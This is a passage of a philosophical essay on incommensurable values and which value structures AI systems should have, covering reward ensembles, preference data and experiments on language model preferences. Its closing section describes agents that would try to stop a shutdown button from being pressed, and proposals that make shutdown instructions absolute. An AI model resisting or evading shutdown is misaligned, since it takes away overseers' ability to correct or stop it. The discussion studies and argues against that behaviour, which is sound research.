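In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns reject the condition on knowledge that Williamson uses to explain why we cannot know where the boundaries of vague words are. They describe cases in which a belief violates the condition and still counts as knowledge. They add that, even if the condition were correct, it would not show that we cannot know these boundaries.

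### Could a more capable evaluator find the answer?

An evaluator with far more information and far better reasoning than any person could remove much of our ignorance of ordinary facts, for instance by predicting more accurately whether a firm will survive. Some facts would remain uncertain, particularly distant consequences and those that depend on what people later decide. But even a perfect forecast would not settle the choice between law and music, because the example already assumes that we know both careers' scores.

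The evaluator might also overcome ignorance of the correct weight, though more through better reasoning than through more information. The evaluator could find inconsistencies in our judgements about careers, or show that income matters only for what people do with it, which would make its weight partly a question about ordinary facts. But reasoning may not lead to a single number. If the only evidence about the weight is rough judgements about cases, the evaluator might narrow the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.55 and get no further. Even a question with an exact answer might be impossible to settle. Flanigan and Halstead mention Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

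On Williamson's account, the evaluator could not overcome ignorance of a vague word's boundary by learning more facts about the careers or reasoning better about what matters. It would be using our phrase "better career", and its verdict could easily have been false if people had used the phrase slightly differently. It could introduce an exact phrase, such as "better when income has a weight of 0.49", and know which career is better in that sense, but that would answer a different question.

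Williamson's explanation depends on our failing to notice how small changes in use change meaning, so it would not apply to an evaluator that could trace all these effects exactly. Such an evaluator would need a complete record of how people use the phrase and an exact rule for getting from use to meaning, and nobody has either. The puzzle about the curtains suggests that even these might not be enough, since its conclusion covers an omniscient deity as well as you. If Magidor and Kearns are right, though, Williamson has not even shown that we cannot know.

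It is also unclear how much it would matter if nobody ever found this boundary. If the weight is 0.49, someone who chooses law has chosen the worse career, but only because people's habits of speech gave "better" one meaning rather than a nearly identical one. She has little reason to regret that, whereas a mistake about value itself would matter more.

### Telling ignorance from incommensurability

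One test is whether careful judges converge as their information improves. Researchers could ask them at which incomes law is clearly worse than music and at which it is clearly better, then ask again after the judges have more facts and have heard one another's arguments. In the two-careers example, the undecided gap runs from an income of about 6.7 to 10. If the judges narrowed the weights to between 0.48 and 0.52, the gap would shrink to between about 7.7 and 8.3.

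| Explanation of the gap | What should happen as judges learn and reflect |
|---|---|
| Unknown facts about the careers | It shrinks as information improves |
| Unknown correct weight | It shrinks with good arguments, perhaps not to a point |
| Unknown boundary of a vague word | It stops shrinking |
| No exact weight, because of vagueness, parity or incomparability | It stops shrinking |

A gap that keeps shrinking is evidence of ignorance, although judges can also converge because they share a bias or defer to the most confident among them. It is harder to interpret a gap that stops shrinking, because Williamson's view predicts this as much as Chang's or Parfit's does. We also can't be sure that it has stopped for good, since another argument might still move the judges.

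Researchers could compare these judgements with those about questions that have hidden answers. They could show people two jars of different shapes and ask which contains more beans, then add a few beans to one jar and ask again. People would often be unable to answer either time, so failing to respond to a small improvement is not by itself a sign of incommensurability. If people said "I don't know" about the jars but "neither" about the careers, even after the researchers had explained the difference between the two answers, that would be some evidence for Chang's description of her committee. It would show that people do not think of hard choices as cases of ignorance, though they could be wrong about that.

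## Whether the logic of "better" rules out incomparability, from 2021

People who say "neither" about the two careers might also be breaking a rule of their own language. You don't need to know what "glof" means to work out that if John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, then John is glofer than Fred. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) use this example in *The case for comparability* to show that transitivity is part of the logic of comparative words, and they argue that completeness is too.

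Their principle, **Comparability**, covers every word F that comes in degrees:

If each of x and y is at least as F as itself, then at least one of them is at least as F as the other.

The principle applies to "better", and also to "funnier", "more probable", "more reason" and "like more". Its first clause sets aside noncomparable things. The word must also keep one meaning throughout, since a seminar and Fifth Avenue are long in different senses. Given the usual definitions of "better" and "equally good", the principle implies that, of any two careers, either one is better or they are equally good, which rules out parity as well as incomparability.

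Donald Regan had defended full comparability in 1997, but only for G. E. Moore's sense of "good", and he argued from the requirements of practical reason. Broome's argument covers all comparatives, but Dorr and colleagues reject his collapsing principle because of a case about weight. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and the statue is definitely not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together. Broome's principle then implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze but lighter than the bronze and crown together. That would mean only some of the crown has become part of the statue, which is absurd.

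### "Not as good as"

Suppose someone says, "Law isn't as good as music, so music is better than law." The inference seems valid whatever the careers are like, but if they are incommensurable, its premise is true and its conclusion is false. The same goes for "Law is no better than music, so music is at least as good as law."

Dorr and colleagues explain these inferences using Comparability and a presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted both in making a claim and in denying it. Someone who says that Ryan's Ferrari is in the garage, or that it isn't, takes for granted that he has one. Likewise, anyone who affirms or denies that law is as good as music takes for granted that "good" applies to each. If "good" does apply to each and Comparability is true, the inferences never lead from a true premise to a false conclusion.

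A believer in incomparability could say instead that speakers take for granted that the two things are comparable, so that the inferences are safe whenever that assumption holds. Suppose Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's but contains more mistakes, and a teacher says, "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A minus." On this view, someone who thinks the papers are incomparable should object that the teacher has assumed they are comparable, but the remark seems fine. The proposal would also make the small-improvement argument very odd, because anyone who stated its first premise would be taking for granted that its conclusion was false.

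Dorr and colleagues respond to the suggestion that people generalise too quickly from the many pairs that are comparable. They point out that most food is not pecan pie, yet nobody thinks that "this is food, so it is not a pecan pie" is a valid inference.

Chang remarks that "at least as good as" might ordinarily cover things on a par. This suggests another reply, that comparability could be true without threatening parity. But then law would be at least as good as music, and music at least as good as improved law, although law is not at least as good as improved law. The ordinary phrase would not be transitive, which is as hard to accept as the failure of the inferences.

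### Good careers and careers that are not good

The second set of arguments starts from **Strong Monotonicity**, the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Flanigan and Halstead used a similar principle against epistemicists who believe in incomparability. Dorr and colleagues do not assume epistemicism and apply the principle to all words that come in degrees. For example, if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara is healthier than Sam.

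An example with three careers shows how the principle threatens incomparability. Two are legal careers that both score 4 on fulfilment but score 7.5 and 8 on income. Suppose the line between good careers and the rest falls between these two. The third is a poorly paid musical career that scores 3.5 on income and 8 on fulfilment.

| Weight on income | Law at 7.5 | Law at 8 | Poorly paid music |
|---|---|---|---|
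| 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 5.3 |

The musical career ranks above both legal careers at one end of the range and below both at the other, so someone who believes in incomparability should say that it is incomparable with each of them.

1. Law at 8 is good, and law at 7.5 is not good.
2. Poorly paid music is neither better nor worse than either legal career.
3. Poorly paid music is either good or not good.
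4. If it is good, then by Strong Monotonicity it is better than law at 7.5, which contradicts step 2.
5. If it is not good, then by Strong Monotonicity law at 8 is better than it, which also contradicts step 2.

If a legal career scores between 4 and 9.5 on income, a musical career that pays 4 points less and scores 8 on fulfilment is unranked against it, and also against a legal career that pays half a point more. So the line for "good" cannot fall anywhere in this range.

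One way out is to keep Strong Monotonicity and deny that any career is incomparable both with a good career and with one that is not good. Dorr and colleagues call the resulting line between good careers and the rest a bottleneck. They find it arbitrary, because income and fulfilment conflict across that line just as they do elsewhere. "Very good" and "one of the best" support similar inferences, so each would need its own bottleneck. Speakers can also draw the line for "very good" in many places. If they could draw it between any career and a slightly better one, no third career could be incomparable with both, and the small-improvement pattern would never occur.

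### Carlson and Risberg's reply

The other response is to reject Strong Monotonicity. In *In defense of value incomparability*, Carlson and Risberg (2024) answer the arguments that start from this principle and argue that some things may be incomparable in value. *Noûs*, which had published the original arguments, printed their reply in September 2025. The reply targets Strong Monotonicity, so defenders of incomparability still need to answer the inferences from "not as good as".

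Suppose, as before, that a good career must score at least 5.5 at every weight, which makes it at least as good as a benchmark career that scores 5.5 on both income and fulfilment. Of the three careers above, only law at 8 is then good, but it is not better than poorly paid music, which leads by 0.6 when the weight on income is 0.4. Strong Monotonicity fails here without contradiction, so the derivation does not refute incomparability by itself.

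The benchmark may explain why a false principle seems so obvious. By transitivity, anything worse than the benchmark is worse than every good career. The inference is therefore safe whenever "not good" describes something worse than the benchmark, and it fails only for things that are unranked against it.

Dorr and colleagues consider a related explanation, that people hear "not happy" as "rather unhappy". They object that if Cassidy is happy and Riley is neither happy nor unhappy, Cassidy still seems to be happier. This objection doesn't apply to the benchmark explanation, since Riley can fall short of the benchmark for "happy" without being unhappy. But the benchmark explanation does less well with general statements. It implies that "Any good career is better than any career that isn't good" is false, though the sentence sounds true without exception.

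The vagueness view avoids this problem. If each weight is one way of making both "good" and "better" exact, poorly paid music is a good career only when the weight on income is below about 0.56. Law at 8 is better than it at every weight above about 0.47. So law is better whenever the musical career is not good, and Strong Monotonicity holds at every weight. The test leaves incomparability consistent, but it favors explaining hard cases by vagueness.

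### Small improvements again

Dorr and colleagues also favour vagueness as an explanation of hard cases. People might say that a man with thinning hair is not bald, but not not bald either. Listeners don't take this as a contradiction, because "not" here means something like "not definitely". It may have the same meaning when someone says that neither of two comedians is funnier and that they are not equally funny. Premises 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument would then convey only that certain comparisons are not definitely true, which is compatible with Comparability.

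As evidence, they point out that philosophers tend to hedge when describing hard cases. Parfit writes that we "might claim" that neither thing is better, and Chang writes that we "rationally judge" this. Philosophers who deny that "better" is transitive, by contrast, state their counterexamples without hedging. This is modest evidence, since an author may hedge only because the example is difficult.

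Dorr and colleagues have a stronger argument against Chang's claim that hard cases do not feel like borderline cases. Imagine a chain of careers that alternates between law and music, with both the legal and the musical careers steadily improving. Each career seems neither better nor worse than the next. For any two neighbours, we would also deny that the later one is good and the earlier one isn't. Together these denials imply that the last career is good only if the first is. If the last is good and the first is dreadful, at least one denial must be false although none seems false, which is typical of vagueness. Dorr and colleagues find no difference in feel between these denials and the judgements that neither neighbour is better. They also doubt that anyone could settle by fiat where the good careers begin and still be puzzled about how the two careers on either side of that point compare.

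If they are right about how such cases feel, Chang cannot use that feeling to show that hard cases are not vague. But the resemblance does not show that hard cases are vague, since different things can feel alike.

They offer a second diagnosis, without committing to it, on which no single context makes all three premises true. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, and a pedant asks whether one CV would have been better if that candidate had taught one more class. The question seems silly because the chair was ignoring small differences. Similarly, someone who first compares law with music may treat everything within a wide band as equally good. In that context, premises 1 and 3 are true, but premise 2 is false, because law and improved law fall within the same band. Once she attends to the difference in salary, the bands narrow and premise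 2 becomes true, but premise 1 or premise 3 becomes false.

The shift cannot be the whole explanation. Once the bands are narrow, Comparability and transitivity together imply that either music is better than law or improved law is better than music. Vagueness or ignorance has to explain why someone who is thinking hard about the salary still can't say which.

### Preference, belief and choice

In a companion paper, *Consequences of comparability* (2021), Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl conclude that everyone, including irrational people, has complete preferences. They also conclude that everyone has an exact numerical degree of confidence in every proposition in which they have any confidence at all, and that there is almost always one particular thing that we ought to do, want or believe.

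Dorr and colleagues' argument about preference depends on the claim that a person prefers tea to coffee if and only if she likes tea more than coffee, and is indifferent if and only if she likes them equally. It sounds incoherent to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it. In Irish, the natural way to say "I prefer tea to coffee" literally means that tea is better with me than coffee, and the Finnish version means that I like tea more. "Like more" is a comparative, so by Comparability she likes one drink more or likes them equally. If she has any preferences involving each drink, she therefore prefers one or is indifferent. De Sousa's woman must then have had a preference or been indifferent all along, and Dorr and colleagues suggest that people mistake the lack of a known preference for the lack of a preference.

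The conclusion about belief conflicts with using sets of probabilities to represent a person's uncertainty. The argument for it relies on Comparability for confidence, including comparisons between people, so either I am at least as confident that it will rain as you are that the train will be late, or the reverse. The conclusion about choice conflicts with Chang's claim that a person's reasons can run out, leaving her to create new ones. "More reason" is a comparative too, so someone choosing between law and music has more reason to choose one of them, or exactly equal reason to choose each.

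Many readers will take these conclusions as grounds to reject Comparability. Dorr and colleagues reply that the link between preferring and liking more also rules out intransitive preferences, because "like more" is transitive. Most theorists think that irrational people do have intransitive preferences, so they already have a reason to question the link and would do better to give it up than to use it against Comparability. This is good advice, but it also weakens the argument that preferences are complete, since anyone who takes it can accept Comparability and still allow incomplete preferences.

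Some decision theorists define preference by behaviour, so that a person prefers a career in law to one in music if she is disposed to choose law. On that definition, someone can clearly lack a preference between two careers and still lack one after the salary in one of them rises slightly. Dorr and colleagues object that this repeats the mistake of the behaviourists, who tried to define mental states by conduct. But an economist who studies patterns of choice can keep the definition and call the pattern something other than preference.

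### From the word to the value

Dorr and colleagues grant that a relation can leave some pairs unranked and still matter. For instance, logicians call one proposition at least as strong as another when it entails the other, and many pairs of propositions are unranked in strength. But Dorr and colleagues claim that "better" does not ordinarily express such a relation, so a theory about one does not solve puzzles that people state with the ordinary word.

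Hájek and Rabinowicz define "better" in terms of permissible preferences, which leaves gaps in the ordering. They answered the linguistic argument by suggesting that their definition could replace the ordinary concept with a more useful one and still help to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Dorr and colleagues respond that this would avoid only a similar conclusion about the new relation, and that the original conclusion would be as troubling as before.

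This is a fair reply to the puzzle, but it leaves open which relation should guide choice. Someone deciding between populations, or careers, wants to know what she has reason to prefer. She has an answer if all permissible preferences agree, but if they differ, learning that one option must be better because of how English works does not help her.

The linguistic argument also does not show that one weight on income is correct. Dorr and colleagues assume that every sentence of the form "p or not p" is true, and note that both supervaluationists and epistemicists can accept this. Both can accept Comparability too, but a supervaluationist will still say that "determinately better" has gaps. In the two-careers example, these are the same gaps that a believer in incomparability finds in "better". The two will also permit the same careers if the supervaluationist permits any option when no other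 is determinately better, and the believer in incomparability permits any option when no other is better.

Rational preference is similar. Someone disposed to refuse every swap between a music career and either legal career has the same dispositions whatever "prefer" means. Money pumps and the dominance arguments may give her a reason to change them, but the logic of "like more" does not, since it applies equally to rational and irrational people.

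## Which formal structure AI values should have, from 2021

In 2021 Goodman objected that a machine trained to maximise a single number cannot represent options as being on a par. Whether that is a defect depends on what makes hard choices hard, since each explanation suggests a different structure for a machine's values. A third career, C, helps distinguish these structures. C scores 6.1 on both income and fulfilment, so its total is 6.1 whatever the weight on income. The totals for law (8, 4) and music (4, 8) each range from 5.6 to 6.4 as that weight varies between 0.4 and 0.6.

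| Explanation of hard choices | Structure for a machine's values | Verdict on law, music and C |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | A partial order | None is better than another, so any will do |
| Vagueness | A set of complete orders, one for each precisification | It is indeterminate which is best |
| Parity | A set of permissible orders, plus a way to commit | Any is permissible until someone commits |
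| Ignorance | One complete order, with probabilities because nobody knows which | C has the highest expected score |
| Comparability principle | One complete order | One is best or some tie, but the principle does not say which |

The verdict for ignorance assumes that the machine treats every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as equally likely to be correct. Law and music then have an expected score of 6.0 each, and C has 6.1. If the machine could learn the correct weight before choosing, its expected score would rise to about 6.21, so it should ask whenever asking would lower its score by less than 0.11 points. If hard choices come from incomparability or parity, there is no correct weight to learn. Someone who answers the machine's question may settle the choice, but she doesn't tell it a fact it had missed.

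The Comparability principle constrains the structure less than the table suggests. It is compatible with both vagueness and ignorance, so its supporters can still give the machine a set of orders or some probabilities. But they can't accept that a partial order fully describes which careers are better.

### What a partial order leaves out

Any set of complete orders yields a partial order containing the comparisons on which every order in the set agrees. We cannot recover the set from the partial order. Suppose one machine has only two weights on income, 0.4 and 0.6, and another has every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. One career's lead over another changes linearly with the weight, so a career that is ahead at both 0.4 and 0.6 is ahead at every weight in between. The two machines therefore rank every pair of careers alike, and every pair of gambles too if they score a gamble by its average.

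They can still differ when there are three options.

| Weight on income | Law | Music | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.1 | Music |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 | C |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.1 | Law |

C is best at weights between 0.475 and 0.525, but not at 0.4 or 0.6. Whether this matters depends on how the machine turns rankings into choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes two rules much like those Rabinowicz compared. Maximality permits an option unless another scores higher on every scoring function, while E-admissibility permits only options that score highest on at least one. Both machines permit C under maximality, but only the machine with every weight permits it under E-admissibility.

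If the machine with two weights then rejects C and tosses a coin between law and music, it does worse by its own standards, because it gives up a score of 6.1 for an average of 6.0 at both weights. A designer can avoid this by including the weights in between or by using maximality.

A partial order over careers also doesn't resolve Hare's coin-toss puzzle unless the designer adds a principle about gambles, but a set of weights resolves it without one.

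### One reward, or a frontier

Wang's **Identification Problem** is that agents designed as optimisers can't tell incommensurable options from options that tie or can be ranked. One of the two basic ways to build an agent with several objectives is to give each objective a weight and add up the results. As Goodman pointed out, this ranks every pair of options.

Or they can have it compute a **Pareto frontier**, the set of options that no other option beats on every objective. An option usually also counts as beaten if another ties with it on some objectives and wins on the rest. Law, music and C are all on the frontier, but a frontier doesn't reliably identify hard choices, because it can also contain pairs that are easy to rank. In Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, neither option beats the other on every objective if the pleasure of cake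 is one of the objectives. Among careers, a legal career that scores (10, 4) is better than a musical career that scores (4, 7) at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, yet both are on the frontier because the musical career is more fulfilling. Computing a frontier amounts to allowing every weight from 0 to 1.

A frontier also cannot distinguish incommensurability from a tie. A shopper might be exactly indifferent between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges, or she might find them incommensurable, but both bundles are on the frontier either way. Wang raises a similar objection to measuring how evenly an agent spreads its probability over the options, since an even split could come from a tie, missing information or incommensurability.

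Wang thinks that this causes three problems for aligning machines with human values. First, many alignment methods need exact weights. Even if experts agreed with complete certainty that several ways of balancing fairness against efficiency are permissible, a machine with a single weighted reward would misrepresent their view. Second, we may distrust a machine that never finds a choice hard, just as we would suspect that something was wrong with Sartre's pupil if he had found his choice easy. Third, learning from behaviour is difficult, as Goodman illustrated with desserts, because a record of someone's choice looks the same whether she had a preference, formed one by deliberating or picked arbitrarily.

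The problem about exact weights is the most serious, because it remains even if everyone agrees and nobody is uncertain. The point about trust is weaker because, as Wang grants, people have long relied on ordinary computer programs that never treat a choice as hard, although AI agents are more general and people supervise them less closely.

Wang credits Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues with making a similar point in 2024 about learning from behaviour. They treated incommensurability as a form of bounded rationality and proposed aligning an AI system with norms suited to its role instead of with people's preferences. Wang replies that such norms can conflict too, so the same hard choices arise. For example, a medical assistant that should respect patients' wishes and protect their health still needs some way to balance the two.

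### Several reward models that must agree

Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models, each with slightly different weights, and having it prefer an option only if every model scores that option higher. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare permissible orderings to a jury. The agent treats a choice as hard when its models rank the options differently, and treats options as equal only when every model scores them equally.

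Suppose the models put weights of 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 on income. Two of them score music higher than law, two score law higher and one scores them equally. When the legal career improves to (8.5, 4), three models score law higher, but the models at 0.4 and 0.45 still score music higher, so the agent still counts the choice as hard. It therefore passes the small-improvement test, which no agent with a single reward model can pass.

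Wang presents this as a conceptual exploration and has not tested whether it is feasible. Running several models would also take more time and money than running one. The ends of any range of weights are arbitrary, yet they affect which choices the agent treats as hard, since dropping the model at 0.4 would make some hard choices easy. What the agent reports to its user also matters. With models only at 0.4 and 0.6, an agent that reported each model's top-ranked option would show its user law and music but never C, which may be the compromise she would have wanted.

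A harder problem is the source of the models' disagreements. Reward models trained on the same data sometimes disagree by accident, which shows only that the training left something uncertain. Wang accepts that this uncertainty is distinct from a difference in values, and wants each model to represent a permissible way of weighing the objectives. Someone would have to choose or check the weights with that in mind, because the agent follows the same procedure whether its models differ about values or about facts.

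Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects to any method that keeps options unranked until the last moment. Spizzirri accepts Isaiah Berlin's view that no common measure ranks values such as liberty and equality, and calls frontiers a real improvement on a single score. But a system that acts must pick one policy from the frontier. It can use an implicit weighting, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which Spizzirri thinks is impractical at scale. Spizzirri also argues that the principle "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it, so a system following it still has to decide which value comes first in each case.

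A single choice reveals little about an agent's weighting. Picking music over law is consistent with any weight on income below 0.5, and picking C from all three careers is consistent with any weight from 0.475 to 0.525. But over thousands of choices, an agent that never wastes an opportunity will act as if it had one fixed weight, for the reason Wentworth and Lorell gave about committees. So Spizzirri is right about the long run, at least for an agent that always acts alone.

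The set is still useful because it lets the agent report which choices were close calls, refer the important ones to its user, and change course when the user decides how to weigh a consideration. Choosing arbitrarily between incommensurable options is also less damaging than Spizzirri suggests. If Lisbon and Barcelona are incommensurable for a traveller, a machine that picks either one has not acted against her values.

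### Preference data with no room for a gap

The structure of an AI system's values depends partly on the data its developers collect. Developers commonly show people two answers from a language model and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a **reward model**, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to score well on it. Benavoli and colleagues object that people must pick one answer and cannot say that the two are incomparable. The data therefore impose completeness before any learning starts.

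Benavoli and colleagues study the consequences with an **assistance game**, a model in which a machine tries to do what a person wants but only the person knows what that is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the game. In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the person first sends the machine a list of her preferences, which it uses to estimate how much she values a new action compared with the status quo. The machine can then carry out the action, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either allows the action or switches the machine off.

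If the person never makes mistakes, the machine cannot do better than to defer, because she will pick whichever outcome is better for her. If she sometimes errs, deferring can lead to a worse outcome, so the machine has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain enough about what she wants. In 1,000 simulated games, each showing the machine 30 error-prone preferences, a machine that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences never deferred.

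Someone who must choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues show that the machine will then treat that person as error-prone, even if they are fully rational. In the two-careers example, suppose a woman's weight on income varies daily between 0.4 and 0.6, so that she picks law half the time and music half the time. A machine that assumes a single score will infer that law and music are about equally good for her and that her answers contain some random error. It will wrongly predict that a slightly better legal career would beat music almost as reliably as it would beat the original legal career. It will also defer to her less, because it treats her reversals as errors.

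The paper distinguishes this from being unable to tell two options apart because their scores are too close. In its model of that case, a person may refuse to choose whenever the scores are within a fixed threshold, which is Luce's semiorder in a new setting. Preference gaps of this kind leave the paper's conclusions about deferring mostly unchanged. Gaps that come from several conflicting scoring functions need a different model, and the paper proposes learning several functions at once from data in which people may keep more than one option. In one demonstration, a program recovered two hidden functions from 100 such choices, up to a rescaling that leaves the choices unchanged.

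Collecting better data would be harder than adding a response option. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can tell "incommensurable" from "equal" or "not sure" without training, and thinks that relying on a few experts would be undemocratic. But researchers could avoid asking people to use the concept. They could ask people to compare A with B, then A+ with A, then A+ with B, and look for the small-improvement pattern in the answers. This requires three questions instead of one, and an improvement that everybody recognises as an improvement.

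### Do language models have complete preferences?

The best-known evidence that language models have consistent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly, in both orders. Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

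This is good evidence against cycles but weak evidence for completeness. The researchers measured completeness by how decisively a model answered, which they call a proxy. A model that values two options equally should split its answers evenly, so an indecisive model can still have complete preferences. If a model can answer only "A" or "B", its answers cannot show a gap in its preferences.

The same difficulty affects *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster 2026), which gave twelve models choices between investments that differ in average return and risk. Most of the models score close to the maximum on its index of completeness. But the index measures the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu, so a model that answered "A" and "B" at random would score perfectly. The paper's other tests are more informative. The models ranked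 investments consistently, but how strongly a model favoured an option could change when that option moved to another position on the menu or when a clearly worse third option was added.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, come closest to testing for the small-improvement pattern, although that was not their aim. They asked seven openly available models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, varying the wording, order and labels. Two tasks had right answers (which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life). In the other two, the models chose which of two jokes is funnier and whom a driverless car should sacrifice.

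Their test relies on a condition that choices must meet if they come from a single ranking with the same kind of random error on every item. If x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. This is a statistical version of the principle that anything better than one of two tied options is better than the other. Suppose a model's answers came from the two-careers example, with the weight on income drawn evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 for each answer.

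| Comparison | How often the first career wins |
|---|---|
| Improved law against law | 100% |
| Law against music | 50% |
| Improved law against music | 65% |

A single ranking with random error would require the last figure to be 100%, but a mixture of complete rankings can easily produce 65%. The example also shows how Mazeika and colleagues could find hardly any cycles in models that mix several rankings, since the preferences among careers here contain no cycle.

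Chawla and colleagues found that, in nearly all cases, the models broke the condition more often than a single ranking with random error allows. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, which in most cases predicted answers on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking. They also estimated how many rankings each model effectively mixes, where 1 means that a single ranking is enough.

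| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A mixture of rankings is not by itself a sign of incommensurable values, because models also produce mixtures when ranking cities by size, which has a definite order. One model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in some of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, but attribute multiple rankings of moral options to a plurality of values. The statistics alone can't distinguish confusion from plural values, as defenders of the ignorance view would expect. Chawla and colleagues also grant that errors correlated across items could produce similar results, and that nobody has checked the inferred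 rankings by another method.

Other researchers have let models decline to choose. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney and compared their answers with people's. In 14 cases, each put to the models 60 times, people went against the majority choice 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and about 6% of the time. When the researchers added an option such as flipping a coin, people chose it much more often than the models did. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models express more indecision.

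*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) provides contrary evidence. In a healthcare vignette with two patients, models chose at random in 82.6% of trials, whereas 67.6% of people chose one particular patient. The models also rated allocating care according to patients' behaviour as much more unfair than people did. They may have chosen at random because they thought a lottery was the fair procedure, which would be a definite judgement rather than a gap in their preferences. How often a model chooses at random therefore depends heavily on the case and is weak evidence of whether its preferences are complete.

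Whatever its own preferences are, a model that acts for someone must recognise gaps in that person's preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of people's rankings and asked questions that the rankings did not always settle. For example, someone's ranking of single items may not settle whether she prefers the bundle with her first and fourth choices or the bundle with her second and third, and the correct answer is then that nobody can tell. All four models almost always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained twenty, and they seldom mentioned that they were assuming the person would prefer it.

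Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer option helped on some tasks, but on one of them Claude then chose it even when the rankings settled the question. Newer models may do better. An assistant that fills gaps in a user's rankings would cause a practical problem, because it turns a partial order into a complete one that the user never endorsed.

None of these experiments is a small-improvement test in the philosophers' sense. To run one, researchers would need pairs of options that a model chooses between about equally often, and a slightly better version of one option that the model picks over the original nearly every time. They could then check whether the better version also beats the other option nearly every time, and repeat the test with an added answer for declining to rank the pair. Even a clear pattern would not show whether the model's values have a gap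 or the model mixes several complete rankings.

### The case for one complete order

Developers already know how to give a machine a complete order. Buchanan and Foster trained an openly available model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched those targets closely. Each level is a single number, so an auditor can check it and a customer can ask for a different one. Nobody has yet tested Wang's ensemble.

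A complete order also makes it easier to treat like cases alike. If an agent uses a different ranking each time, two people with the same medical history may get different advice about the same treatment. An agent with one order gives both people the same advice, apart from random error. An agent with a set of orders and a fixed rule for choosing among unranked options can do this too, but then it acts on a complete order and uses the set only to record which choices were close.

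Completeness also protects an agent that makes many decisions from money pumps and missed trades. These points are strongest for minor and frequent choices, such as a delivery robot's route. They are weaker when a developer's choice of 0.5 rather than 0.45 would settle an important trade-off for millions of people who never agreed to it.

A single ranking need not come from a weighted sum. Benavoli and colleagues propose that an instruction to shut down should have absolute priority over an agent's other goals, so that no amount of success at a task could justify evading it. With finite weights, a large enough reward for the task might outweigh the instruction. A ranking with absolute priorities can still compare every pair of options, so their proposal gives a safety argument against a simple weighted reward but not against completeness.

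Another safety argument favours a gap. According to Benavoli and colleagues, Elliott Thornley proved that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and that an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. He also proved that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. An agent with no preference about whether the button is pressed would lack both motives. Indifference would not be enough, because a slight advantage on either side would break the tie, but a gap could survive such an advantage. Under the usual rule, though, a gap permits either option, so the agent would also need a rule against interfering with the button.
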